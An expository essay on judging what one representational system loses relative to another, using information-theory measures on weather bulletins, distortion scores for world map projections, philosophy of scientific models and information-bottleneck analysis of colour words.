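# Judging what is lost when one model of the world is compressed into another

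## How one model of the world can be measured against another

A representational system is anything whose states stand for states of something else, such as a road map, the colour words of a language, a theory in physics or a trained neural network. All of these systems compress, in that they hold far less detail than the things they stand for, and much of their usefulness comes from that. Anyone who relies on one has reason to ask what the compression left out and whether it got anything wrong. The usual way to find out is to choose a second system to treat as correct, then work out which of its distinctions are missing from the first. The tools for this come mostly from information theory, with some from the philosophy of science.

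Checking a street map against the street itself takes some knowledge of the street, which comes from a perception, a photograph, a survey or a neighbour's word. Each of these is already a description, with omissions and errors of its own. Some philosophers hoped to avoid depending on descriptions by starting from raw sensation, free of any theory. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought this hopeless. As Verhaegh explains in *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, a study of how Quine's views developed, Quine held that people's ideas about what their senses deliver already rest on theory, so that sense data "are posits too". A commenter on *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, a forum essay about how photographs of a city become a street map, makes a similar point about accuracy, saying that the map is accurate relative to some other model, one that would take the photographs as evidence.

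Some maps are still better than others. A surveyor with better instruments can find a mistake in a map, but does so by comparing the map with a survey, which is itself a model of the land.

### Four choices

Suppose a weather service issues a one-word bulletin each morning: sun, cloud, rain or snow. Over the years, the word has been sun on half of the days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth. A local newspaper reprints the bulletin but has room only for "dry" or "wet". How much does a reader of the newspaper miss?

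To make the comparison, the investigator must specify four things. The *object system* is the representational system being examined, here the newspaper's weather box. The *canonical system* is the rival system that the investigator treats as correct during the comparison, here the bulletin. The *translation map* is the rule that pairs states of one system with states of the other, here sun and cloud with "dry", and rain and snow with "wet". The *measure* turns the mismatch into a number.

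The word "canonical" describes a system's role in the comparison and doesn't imply that the system is good. The bulletin omits wind and temperature, and a meteorologist could instead make it the object system and use radar records as the canonical one. The choice still affects the result, because a comparison can only reveal distinctions that the canonical system contains. If neither the bulletin nor the newspaper distinguishes hail from rain, no measure will show that hail is missing.

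The translation map is easier to overlook. Suppose a typesetter prints "wet" on every dry day and "dry" on every wet one. The weather box is wrong every day if the words have their usual meanings, but a reader who has noticed the swap learns as much from it as before. Shannon (1948) gave the general condition in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. A receiver can undo a fixed change to a signal as long as no two different signals come out the same. The swap meets this condition, but merging rain and snow into "wet" does not, so a reader with only the newspaper cannot tell which of the two fell.

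People inside a compressed system tend not to notice that it has merged distinct things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, describes this problem in *Fallacies of Compression*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. On a paper map of California at a scale of a million to one, two leaves a centimetre apart on a pavement fall on the same point. Concepts merge things in the same way, but without our noticing. A young child has one idea, "sound", where an adult may have two, vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing. To the child, there seems to be only one thing. Yudkowsky also describes a detective whose file on Carol records that she wore red and that she has black hair. The detective may doubt either fact without ever suspecting that Carol has an identical twin. It is easier to doubt an entry in a file than to wonder whether there should be two files. A canonical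 system that already has two files supplies the distinction that is hard to think of from inside, which is a large part of why outside comparison is useful.

### Leaving out and getting wrong

A newspaper that describes a snowy day as "wet" leaves something out, while one that describes it as "dry" is wrong. Omission and distortion are harder to tell apart in scientific models.

Suárez and Bolinska (2021), in *Informative Models*, treat a scientific model as a communication channel from the thing modelled to the scientist, and they use two of Shannon's terms to classify its failings. *Equivocation* is information at the source that never reaches the receiver, and *noise* is whatever the receiver gets that did not come from the source. Leaving features out of a model, which philosophers call abstraction, resembles equivocation. Adding features that the target lacks, which they call idealization,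 resembles noise. For example, the old model of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls omits viscosity, which gases have but the balls do not. Billiard balls also have colour and shine, which molecules lack, so anyone who attributed these to the gas would be mistaken.

The same model can either omit or distort, depending on how it is read. Physics students, for example, learn equations for a pendulum that have no friction term. If the missing term means "no information about friction", the model omits friction, but if it means "friction is zero", the model distorts, because every real pendulum has some friction. The two readings share the same equations and differ only in the translation map, which specifies what the missing term means.

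The analogy with noise has a weakness. Shannon's noise measures unpredictable variation, so a false property that never varies, such as the lack of friction in a model pendulum, adds nothing to it. A measure of missing information will therefore not necessarily detect steady, systematic error, which needs a separate measure. Suárez and Bolinska offer their proposal as an analogy and expect exact figures to be hard to get in practice, which seems right.

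### Counting the loss in bits

The basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about which state will turn up. For a variable X whose states x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the states and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. For the bulletin this gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits a day. The number has a concrete meaning. A clerk who wants to telegraph the bulletin in zeros and ones can send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. Common weather gets a short code and rare weather a long one, and over the years the clerk sends 1.75 digits a day on average. No code that allows perfect recovery can do better. Shannon used a source with just these four probabilities to illustrate the theorem.

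The newspaper prints "dry" three days in four and "wet" one day in four. The same formula gives its weather box an entropy of 0.81 bits. The bulletin determines what the newspaper prints, so all 0.81 bits are information about the bulletin, and the bulletin's other 0.94 bits are lost.

*Conditional entropy* arrives at the 0.94 directly. It is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y:

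H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Here p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x|y) is the probability of x given y. On a "dry" day the reader knows that sun is twice as likely as cloud, which leaves 0.92 bits of doubt. On a "wet" day rain and snow are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average, weighted by how often each word appears, is ¾ × 0.92 + ¼ × 1 = 0.94 bits.

Shannon called this quantity equivocation. He imagined an observer who sees both what went into a channel and what came out, and who sends corrections to the receiver along a side line. He proved that the smallest capacity that will do for the side line is the conditional entropy. So a person with the bulletin would have to send, on average, 0.94 bits of corrections a day to a person with only the newspaper.

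What the newspaper does preserve is the *mutual information* between it and the bulletin:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

In the example, that is 1.75 − 0.94 = 0.81 bits. The right-hand form compares how often two states occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If the newspaper chose its word by tossing a coin, the ratio would be 1 for every pair, so the logarithm and the mutual information would both be 0. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, argues that the same arithmetic applies to signs with internal structure, such as the maps that animals and people seem to carry in their heads, because relations between the parts of a sign can carry information about relations between the things they stand for. Without some such extension, the measure would apply to little beyond simple signs such as weather boxes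 and warning lights.

Whether a total of 0.94 bits matters to a reader depends on what they want to know, and the calculation works just as well for a single question as for the whole bulletin.

| What the reader wants to know | Uncertainty before seeing the newspaper | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four kinds of weather? | 1.75 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Wet or dry? | 0.81 bits | 0 |
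| Is it snowing? | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Is it sunny? | 1 bit | 0.69 bits |

The newspaper is as good as the bulletin for someone deciding whether to hang out washing, but for someone who has to know about snow, a gap of a quarter of a bit remains, all of it from the wet days. This more or less explains the puzzle in *The Missing Math of Map-Making* of how a street map can be accurate although its makers discarded nearly everything in the photographs behind it. One commenter there adds the complication that most people want the layout of the streets and would gladly lose the billboards, while an advertising executive might want the opposite.

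The figures also depend on how finely the canonical system divides things into categories. If the weather service began to distinguish two equally common sorts of cloud, the newspaper's loss would rise from 0.94 to 1.19 bits, even though the newspaper itself had not changed. Suárez and Bolinska argue similarly, about scientific models, that how much information a phenomenon contains depends on a prior description of its parts. The weather has no amount of information independent of how it is described.

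Mutual information also can't detect consistently swapped labels, because it depends only on how often states occur together. When the typesetter swaps "wet" and "dry", the newspaper still shares 0.81 bits with the bulletin, although every word in it is false on the ordinary reading. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Random errors, however, do lower mutual information. In Shannon's example, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 one might guess, because the receiver can't tell which digits are wrong.

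### When the probabilities are wrong

For systematic error a different quantity helps, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, also known as relative entropy. It compares two sets of probabilities for the same states. If p holds the canonical probabilities and q those of the object system, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The online notes *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* describe relative entropy as the inefficiency of assuming distribution q when the true distribution is p. For the telegraph clerk, it is the number of extra digits the clerk sends each day by designing the code around the wrong probabilities.

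Suppose a tourist leaflet gives dry and wet days a probability of ½ each, while years of weather bulletins give dry days ¾ and wet days ¼. If the bulletins are canonical, the divergence is ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½), or 0.19 bits a day. If the leaflet is canonical, it is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 0.21 bits a day. The two results differ because the formula weights each kind of day by its canonical probability. The leaflet gives more weight to wet days, and the bulletins' probability for those days is too low by the leaflet's standard.

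The divergence can happen to be the same in both directions. Between the four-word bulletin and a forecast that treats all four kinds of weather as equally likely, it is 0.25 bits either way, as Monash University's *Information KL* notes for the same set of probabilities. The two directions can also differ enormously. If the leaflet gives snow no chance and snow sometimes falls, the divergence is infinite, as MathWorld's *Relative Entropy* notes for any case where q rules out something that p allows. If the snowless leaflet is canonical instead, the divergence is finite. A reported divergence between two models is therefore ambiguous unless the investigator says which one is canonical.

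Mann explains how closely the two measures are connected. Before opening the newspaper, a reader has the long-run probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The rarer word, "wet", shifts them to 0, 0, ½ and ½, a divergence of 2 bits from the starting probabilities. The word "dry" shifts them by only 0.42 bits. The average of the two divergences, weighted by how often each word appears, is 0.81 bits, which is again the mutual information.

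### What a loss costs a decision

Losing the same number of bits can do more or less harm, depending on what is at stake. Suppose a town council pays 1,000 euros to grit its roads, and each snowfall on ungritted roads costs 4,000 euros in accidents. With the bulletin, the council grits only when snow is coming, at an average cost of 125 euros a day. With the newspaper, it cannot tell snow from rain, so it does best to grit on every wet day, at an average cost of 250 euros a day. The missing quarter of a bit therefore costs it 125 euros a day. If accidents cost only 1,500 euros per snowfall, a council relying on the newspaper would do better not to grit at all, and the same quarter of a bit would cost it about 63 euros a day.

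Continuous signals cannot be transmitted perfectly, so Shannon considered how to measure the fidelity of an imperfect transmission. He argued that any reasonable measure can be written as the average of a function that scores how undesirable it is to receive y when x was sent. For speech, the measure might be the share of words that listeners misunderstand. The mathematics doesn't determine which function to use, so somebody has to choose one before applying it.

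One could try to avoid picking particular stakes by asking for a system that is better whatever the stakes, as the *Blackwell order* does. It ranks one information channel above another only if the best decisions based on it do at least as well for every possible table of payoffs. The bulletin ranks above the newspaper because anyone with the bulletin can merge the words at home. Many pairs of channels have no ranking at all. The order can also disagree with a ranking by mutual information. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that a channel can carry less information than another for every distribution of inputs and still serve some decision-maker better. This can happen even when the less informative channel is the other one with some of its inputs merged beforehand, contrary to the intuition that coarse-graining, the merging of detailed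 states into cruder ones, can only do harm. Merging the outputs, as the newspaper does, never helps any decision-maker. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) starts from the same counterexample and looks for a narrower class of decision-makers whose preferences would match the ranking by information.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a decision-based measure to summaries written by language models. The study used 300 management-discussion sections from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of calls in which executives present their results. GPT-5.4-mini cut each document to a fixed number of bullet points, roughly 4% of the original length. Two other models then read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities for a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the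 shares. The full document was canonical, the reading model was the translation map, and the main measure was how often the most likely view changed between the full document and the summary.

The models' decisions changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls when they read summaries instead of the full documents. Some of this was random variation. When Lee and colleagues had the same models read the full documents again, decisions changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The summaries mostly avoided making things up, but in the filings the share of facts that qualify a headline result, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% in the originals to 9% in the summaries. Adding the dropped qualifications back to summaries that had flipped a decision restored the original decision in 37% of the filing cases, against 16 to 19% when the same number of boilerplate or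 random facts was added. Prompting the summarizer to keep such context lowered the flip rate for filings to 21.2%. Leaving out facts therefore distorted decisions, and a check for false statements alone could have passed many of these summaries.

The readers in this experiment were small, cheap models rather than human analysts. In a commercial forecasting product, a more careful method, which drafts several summaries and checks their disagreements against the source, matched later share returns 8.3% better than the original documents did. The full text, which is the canonical system here, was therefore apparently not the best guide to later returns, although it was the right yardstick for whether a summary preserved a decision.

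### Checking everything at once

In each of these comparisons, someone trusts the canonical system while the comparison lasts. They can test that system later by treating another as canonical, which is local assessment. Global assessment would require a person to check all of their representations together, leaving nothing to check them against. Quine argues in a passage of *Word and Object*, which appears under the title *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity*, that anyone who examines a conceptual scheme works within some conceptual scheme: "There is no such cosmic exile." His favourite image for this came from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes it, science is a boat whose crew must repair it piece by piece while afloat, never in port. Alfred Tarski's theorem that certain formal languages cannot define their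 own truth gives a precise form to a related difficulty in logic. Scientists face a related practical difficulty, because the data they use to test a model come from other models. How much this should worry anyone is open to dispute. Quine thought it reasonable to start from the best science available and improve it from within. But Verhaegh points out that the lack of an outside standpoint does not by itself justify trusting that science, because a sceptic can agree that nobody has such a standpoint and still deny that anyone is entitled to rely on their own conceptual scheme.

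People make local assessments all the time. Cartographers work out how a flat map distorts the surface of a globe, and linguists compare the colour words of a language with a standard set of colour samples. Physicists compare a theory that tracks a few large-scale quantities with one that tracks every particle, and biologists compare what an animal perceives with what scientific instruments detect. Logicians use a richer language to describe the truths of a poorer one, and scientists compare models with data. With neural networks, researchers have compared the street plan implicit in a trained network with the real streets, replaced networks with simpler models that people can study, and tried to match a network's inner workings to a known algorithm or to another network. The canonical system is much more secure in some of these cases than in others. Hardly anyone doubts the globe, but the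 algorithm that a researcher reads into a network may be little more than a guess.

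## Flat maps of the Earth

When a world map is drawn on paper, the object system is the flat map and the canonical system is the globe. Cartographers turn the globe into a map using a *projection*, a rule that gives each latitude and longitude a place on the paper. Any number of maps can use the same projection, because the mapmaker still has to choose borders, colours and labels. Every projection distorts something, and mathematicians have understood why since the 1820s.

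### Why no flat map keeps every distance to scale

A rope 10,000 km long with one end fixed at the North Pole would just reach the equator. A walker who carried the free end once around the equator would cover 40,000 km. On a flat plain, the same rope would trace a circle about 62,800 km around. So a flat map that shows every distance from the pole to scale must draw the equator 57% too long.

Shorter ropes give a smaller mismatch, but there is always one. On a sphere of radius R, a circle whose radius along the surface is r has a circumference of 2πR sin(r/R), which is less than the 2πr of a flat circle. In 1827 the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss built a general theorem around this kind of mismatch. Gauss defined the curvature of a surface by the way it bends in space, then proved that someone confined to the surface could work it out from distances alone. If C is the circumference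 of a small circle of radius r, the curvature is

K = lim 3(2πr − C) / (πr³), as r shrinks to 0

which comes to 1/R² for a sphere and 0 for a flat sheet. A map that kept every distance to scale would have to keep the curvature too, apart from a constant factor, and no constant factor turns 1/R² into 0. Rolling a sheet into a tube changes no distance within the sheet, so a label fits a tin smoothly, but nobody can wrap a ball in paper without creasing it. The theorem holds for a town plan as much as for a world map. In a plan 20 km across, though, the mismatch in the circumference is less than one part in two million, and no town planner need worry about it.

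### The Mercator projection

The Flemish cartographer Gerard Mercator published his projection in 1569, for navigators. It shows the meridians as parallel vertical lines, although on the globe they meet at the poles. The circle of latitude φ is cos φ times as long as the equator, but a Mercator map draws both at the same length, so it stretches everything at that latitude east to west by 1/cos φ. It also stretches everything north to south by the same factor, which preserves the shapes of small areas. At 60 degrees the cosine is ½, so lengths double and areas quadruple.

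Adding up the northward stretching from the equator gives the height of each latitude on the paper, in units of the globe's radius:

y = ln tan(π/4 + φ/2)

The exaggeration grows without limit towards the poles, so every printed Mercator map stops short of them. allAfrica's *New World Map Makes Africa Look Bigger* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 14 times true size for countries nearer the poles. By the formula, the map doubles areas at 45 degrees and multiplies them by 14 at about 74½ degrees, a latitude that crosses Greenland.

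Navigators accepted all this because the map preserves angles. A straight line on it crosses every meridian at the same angle, so a sailor can rule a line to the port, read off one compass bearing and hold it for the whole voyage, though this usually isn't the shortest route.

### Tissot's ellipses

The French mathematician Nicolas Auguste Tissot showed how a projection distorts each place by projecting a tiny circle from the globe onto the map. The circle always becomes an ellipse, because any smooth projection stretches or squeezes a small enough patch in two perpendicular directions. If the ellipse's long and short half-axes are a and b times the circle's radius, then a/b measures how much the map distorts shape there, and ab measures how much it enlarges area.

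A Mercator map is *conformal*, meaning that the ellipses are all circles, but they grow towards the poles. On an *equal-area* map the ellipses all have the same area, but some are squashed. No map can be both conformal and equal-area, because a would equal b everywhere and ab would be constant. Then a and b would each be constant and every length would be to scale, which Gauss's theorem rules out.

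### One score for six errors

Tissot's ellipses describe a map point by point and miss some distortions that show up across a continent. Goldberg and Gott (2008), in *Flexion and Skewness in Map Projections of the Earth*, defined two of these by imagining a truck that drives straight ahead over the globe at constant speed and tracking its image on the map. The map has *flexion*, or bending, if the image turns, and *skewness*, or lopsidedness, if the image speeds up or slows down. The border between the United States and Canada along the 49th parallel is a straight line on a Mercator map, yet a driver following it eastwards would have to keep the wheel turned slightly to the left. The straight route on the globe between two points on that parallel runs through Canada and looks bent on the map.

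Goldberg and Gott measured six errors:

- I, shape: the root-mean-square of ln(a/b)
- A, area: the root-mean-square deviation of ln(ab) from its average
- F, flexion: the average bending, in degrees per degree of travel
- S, skewness: the average change of speed, scaled in the same way
- D, distance: the root-mean-square of ln(map distance ÷ globe distance) for random pairs of points
- B, cuts: the total length of the cuts needed to open the globe out, divided by 720 degrees

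Because of the logarithms, doubling a distance counts as the same size of error as halving it. The 30,000 sample points for each projection were spread evenly over the globe. Spreading them evenly over the map instead would have given Mercator an infinite error, because its polar regions extend without limit.

To combine the six, Goldberg and Gott borrowed a method from an earlier study by Laskowski. They divided each error by the error of the equirectangular projection, which simply plots longitude across and latitude up, then squared the results and added them:

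score = (I/0.51)² + (A/0.41)² + (F/0.64)² + (S/0.60)² + (D/0.449)² + (B/0.25)²

The equirectangular map scores 6 by definition, and a globe would score 0. The best map tested was the Winkel Tripel, a compromise that National Geographic already used for its world maps. The last two rows of the table come from a sequel, *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel* (Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei, 2021).

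| Projection | I | A | F | S | D | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercator | 0 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.440 | 0.25 | 8.31 |
| Equirectangular | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.449 | 0.25 | 6.00 |
| Eckert IV (equal-area) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.390 | 0.25 | 5.85 |
| Winkel Tripel | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.374 | 0.25 | 4.56 |
| Gott–Wagner | 0.395 | 0.319 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.25 | 4.50 |
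| Two-sided disc | 0.239 | 0.129 | 0.462 | 0.062 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.88 |

### Who chooses the weights

Goldberg and Gott say the weighting is "certainly not unique", and removing a single term is enough to change the ranking. More than half of Mercator's score comes from area, and without that term Mercator scores 4.1 against the Winkel Tripel's 4.3.

The equirectangular map is an odd choice of divisor. Goldberg and Gott follow precedent in using it, and Gott and colleagues add that it is the first and simplest projection in a standard history of the subject, but that has nothing to do with how much people mind distorted continents. Dividing by its errors gives more weight to the kinds of error it keeps small. If the Winkel Tripel's errors are used instead, the Winkel Tripel scores 6 and the Gott–Wagner about 6.9, which reverses their ranking. Mercator couldn't be the divisor because its shape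 error is zero.

Sampling evenly over the globe is also a choice, because it gives a square kilometre of the Pacific the same weight as one in Europe. A publisher who cared only about land, or about where people live, would sample differently.

Even the list of errors reflects its designers' prior view of which maps people would want, which is partly why the score works well. Goldberg and Gott point out that someone could cut the globe into hundreds of thin petals, arrange them like a sunflower and preserve shapes and areas almost perfectly. That map doesn't get the best score because cuts are penalized. Stretching the petals to fill the gaps would avoid the penalty but make the skewness very large.

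### A map with two sides

Most of this argument does not apply to the two-sided disc, because all six of its errors are smaller than the Winkel Tripel's, so it scores better under any weighting. The disc shows the Northern Hemisphere on the front and the Southern on the back, each with its pole at the centre and distances from the pole drawn to scale. To measure from Cairo to Cape Town, the reader stretches a string over the rim. No distance on the disc is wrong by more than 22.2%, whereas on the Winkel Tripel neighbouring islands on either side of the cut in the Pacific can lie at opposite ends of the sheet.

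Gauss's theorem still applies to the disc. Each face is flat, so each must distort, and at the rim shapes are stretched by π/2 to 1, which is the 57% of the rope at the pole. All the curvature of the sphere, 4π in total, is concentrated at the edge. The disc does better because it flattens half the globe at a time without cutting it. Extending the same projection past the equator to the South Pole on a single sheet gives a score of about 9.0 on Goldberg and Gott's figures, which is worse than Mercator's.

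One objection to the disc is that nobody can see all of it at once. Gott and colleagues consider adding a penalty for this but decide against it, because nobody can see a whole globe at once either, and a globe must count as perfect. That is consistent, but it means the score measures only likeness to a globe. Many people buy a flat map so that they can hang the whole world on a wall, and the score doesn't include that benefit. The disc also has a larger shape error than Mercator, 0.239 compared with zero, so a navigator who needs true angles has no reason to switch.

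### What a map contains and what a reader can use

None of these distortions involves much loss of information in Shannon's sense. A projection sends different places on the globe to different places on the paper. The exceptions are slight: a meridian along the cut appears twice, a pole may turn into a line, and Mercator leaves the poles out. Anyone who knows the formula can run it backwards. For Mercator, the latitude is

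φ = 2 arctan(eʸ) − π/2

and from the latitudes and longitudes of two places a computer can find the true distance between them. So the mutual information between real positions and drawn positions is about as high as the printing allows.

Printing a Mercator map loses the least detail in the north, even though the map distorts size the most there. On a map one metre wide, a tenth of a millimetre covers 4 km at the equator but only 2 km at 60 degrees north, so each square kilometre of southern Norway gets four times as much paper as one in Kenya.

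Suppose a reader measures the distance between Oslo and Helsinki, both close to 60 degrees north, with a ruler and the scale that holds at the equator. The reader gets nearly 1,600 km, although the cities are about 790 km apart. The map still contains the right distance, which a reader could get by halving the measurement. As with the newspaper that swapped "wet" and "dry", the fault lies in the translation map, which for this reader is a ruler and a single scale. Unlike the swap, this fault can't be noticed and corrected with one simple rule, because the correction changes with latitude.

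The AI researcher Alex Flint came to the same gap through a more general question. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a sequence of forum posts, asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in some part of a closed system. One possible answer is that this part comes to resemble the thing known. If investigators searched an old sailing ship and found sheets of paper with the nearby coastline drawn on them, they could fairly say that knowledge was building up on board. But a computer file storing the same coastline is no less a piece of knowledge, and looking for a likeness in a single snapshot would miss it because the file looks nothing like a coast.

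Mutual information works for the computer file, because it does not depend on how the file encodes the coast. Flint imagines a computer with a camera that searches a shipping container for an object and records where it is. If the computer repeats the search many times with the object in different places, its memory will vary with the object's position, whatever the format. Flint's counterexample is the computer's metal case. Light bouncing off the object also strikes the case and leaves tiny changes in it, so in principle the case could carry as much information about the object as the memory does. No one would call that knowledge, since no one could use it. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and that the missing part has to do with whether the information is useful and accessible.

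One commenter on Flint's posts replied that the case would look much less informative to anyone unsure what other light had struck it. Another replied that its traces, unlike the computer's record, would vanish under slightly coarser measurement. Both replies seem right, and they narrow the counterexample without removing it. World maps show the same point without the exotic physics. A table of a million latitudes and longitudes, a Mercator map and a globe can all hold the same coastlines to the same precision. The table looks nothing like the Earth, and a sailor with a pencil could do little with it, but a computer could plot a course from it at once. What a person can get out of a representation depends on their tools and training, which a figure in bits leaves out.

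Philosophers of science have also become wary of explaining representation by resemblance. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg find that account inadequate and defend their own, in which a model comes with a *key*, a rule for converting features of the model into claims about its target. A map's projection formula is a key in this sense.

### Fidelity for a purpose

On 4 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on map projections, by 164 votes to 1 according to Yieke (2026), in *‘Correct the map’*. The resolution recommended the equal-area Equal Earth projection for some uses and discouraged Mercator for most. Political Geography Now's *Africa and the World Map* (2026) explains that the Assembly did not choose an official world map, although many headlines said it had. The supporters wanted Africa to appear at its proper size next to Europe and North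 America. Equal Earth achieves that but stretches the continent somewhat, and Political Geography Now points out that Africa's outline on a globe looks closer to the one on a Mercator map. In terms of Goldberg and Gott's score, the Assembly gave a heavy weight to area and a light one to shape. That is sensible for comparing countries but would be a poor choice for plotting a compass course.

Philosophers have often used maps to argue that accuracy depends on purpose. Winther traces this history in *Models and Maps*. Stephen Toulmin held in 1953 that choosing a projection does not falsify a map, since a map with no projection would not be a map. Philip Kitcher went further and called the map of the London Underground exact, given its conventions. Under those conventions, the map represents which stations connect but not how far apart they are.

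Michael Weisberg has turned the idea into something like a formula. Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, lists features of the model and of its target, gives each feature a weight, and computes

similarity = weight of shared features ÷ (weight of shared features + weight of unshared features)

This is 1 if the two share everything on the list and 0 if they share nothing. The purpose determines what goes on the list and how much each item weighs. Weisberg gives the example of two models of old beech forests, built to find out why such forests grow in patches. The first is a flat grid, and the second stacks four layers of height on every square. Weisberg thinks it would be wrong to say the flat grid misrepresents the height of the trees, because it isn't meant to represent height. Weisberg's book *Simulation and Similarity* separates two kinds of *fidelity criteria*, the standards a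 modeller sets for a model. Dynamical criteria specify how close the model's output must come to what really happens, and representational criteria specify how well its structure must match the target's. For a sea chart, a dynamical criterion might be that ships steering by it arrive within a mile of port, and a representational criterion might be that it shows every angle correctly.

Weisberg admits that scientists could rarely write down a full set of weights, and expects them to pick out a few special features and weight the rest equally. Goldberg and Gott did write down a full set, but they based it on a reference projection rather than on what anyone wanted a map for. This is probably why it is so hard to say what a score of 4.56 is useful for.

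In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker explains that some people judge a model by how accurate and complete it is, others by its similarity to its target in relevant respects, and others by its fitness for a purpose. Parker defends the last view, on which a model is adequate if a certain kind of user, working by a certain method in certain circumstances, will very likely achieve the goal with it. For finding the distance from Oslo to Helsinki, a Mercator map is adequate for someone with the formula but inadequate for a schoolchild with a ruler. However, mapmakers often don't know who will use their maps. Wallis (2026) raises the same problem for scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from the study of microbes, Wallis argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who produce the data are not the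 people who use them.

A different objection is that some errors are errors whatever the map's purpose. Many seventeenth-century maps showed California as an island, which is wrong under any projection. This suggests that such errors can be separated from projection distortions by reversing the projection. Reversing the Mercator formula restores Greenland's correct size, but the resulting globe still has a channel between California and the mainland. A commenter on *The Missing Math of Map-Making* suggests a similar test, borrowed from algebra, in which a map may omit anything as long as every relation it shows is true of the land.

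A reader's purpose determines which errors matter to them, but it has no bearing on whether California is an island. A defender of purpose can reply that the false channel does no harm to someone planning a trip to Peru, though it is still an error. Parker's view can accommodate this, since representing something accurately can count as a purpose. However, anyone who wants an accurate flat map still has to say which properties should be accurate, because Gauss's theorem implies that no flat map can preserve both shapes and areas.

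### The globe is a model too

All of these measurements assume that the Earth is a sphere, but it bulges at the equator, where its radius is about 21 km greater than at the poles. On a desk globe 30 cm across, the diameter would be one millimetre greater at the equator than from pole to pole. Geographers who need more precision replace the sphere with an *ellipsoid*, a slightly flattened ball. For a world map the difference hardly matters. Gott and colleagues calculated the scale of a 12-inch disc as 1,036.4 miles to the inch for the sphere and 1,035.8 for the ellipsoid, a difference of 0.06%, while stretching on the disc reaches 57%.

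The ellipsoid is itself a simplification. Rock of uneven density raises the sea slightly in some places and lowers it in others, so surveyors also use the *geoid*, the surface that calm sea water would form if it could spread beneath the continents. The geoid differs from the ellipsoid by up to about 100 metres, which is too little to see on a globe but matters to an engineer laying out a canal. Satellite positioning gives heights above the ellipsoid, and water can flow between two points that have the same height by that measure.

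## Colour words in human languages

English speakers call grass green and the sky blue, while speakers of many other languages use one word for both. Every colour vocabulary is a severe compression, because people can see far more shades than they have names for. To find out what a vocabulary loses, researchers usually use CIELAB, a standard model of perceived colour, as the reference. It gives each colour three coordinates, one for lightness and two that together give hue and saturation, and the distance between two nearby colours corresponds roughly to how different they look.

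Most of the data come from the World Color Survey, which Brent Berlin and Paul Kay set up to test their 1969 claim that languages gain colour words in a fixed order: dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. As *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes, the survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each. The speakers named 330 coloured chips, one at a time. Of these, 320 combine 40 hues with eight levels of lightness, each at the strongest saturation available, and the other ten run from white through grey to black. Speakers of the same language often disagree about a chip, so each chip's result is a set of proportions, such as 20 speakers out of 24 for one word and four for another.

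### A speaker, a word and a listener

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used these proportions to measure how much information colour words lose. They imagined a speaker who sees a chip and wants a listener to know its colour. Perception is imprecise, so the speaker has in mind a blurred patch of colour space. Formally, this is a set of probabilities m(u) over colours u, highest at the chip's own colour and falling away on all sides in a bell curve. The speaker says a word w with probability q(w|m), which comes from the survey. The listener knows how people use the words and how often each colour comes up, and averages all the meanings that the word could have expressed:

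m̂(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

The sum runs over the possible meanings, each weighted by its probability given the word. This ideal listener is the translation map. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's m and the listener's m̂, averaged over everything speakers might want to say.

A language could avoid nearly all of this loss by having a separate word for every chip, but few people would want to learn 330 colour words. Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* deals with trade-offs of this kind. For each level of distortion that people will tolerate, it gives the smallest number of bits that will do. The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a version that scores distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On this approach, an efficient vocabulary is one that minimizes

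F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The first term is *complexity*, the mutual information between the speaker's meaning and the word. It is zero if speakers use one word for everything, and it grows as they draw finer distinctions. The second is *accuracy*, the mutual information between the word and the colour. The average loss equals I(M;U) − I(W;U), and I(M;U) doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so raising accuracy by one bit lowers the loss by one bit. The number β is the amount of complexity worth accepting for one more bit of accuracy.

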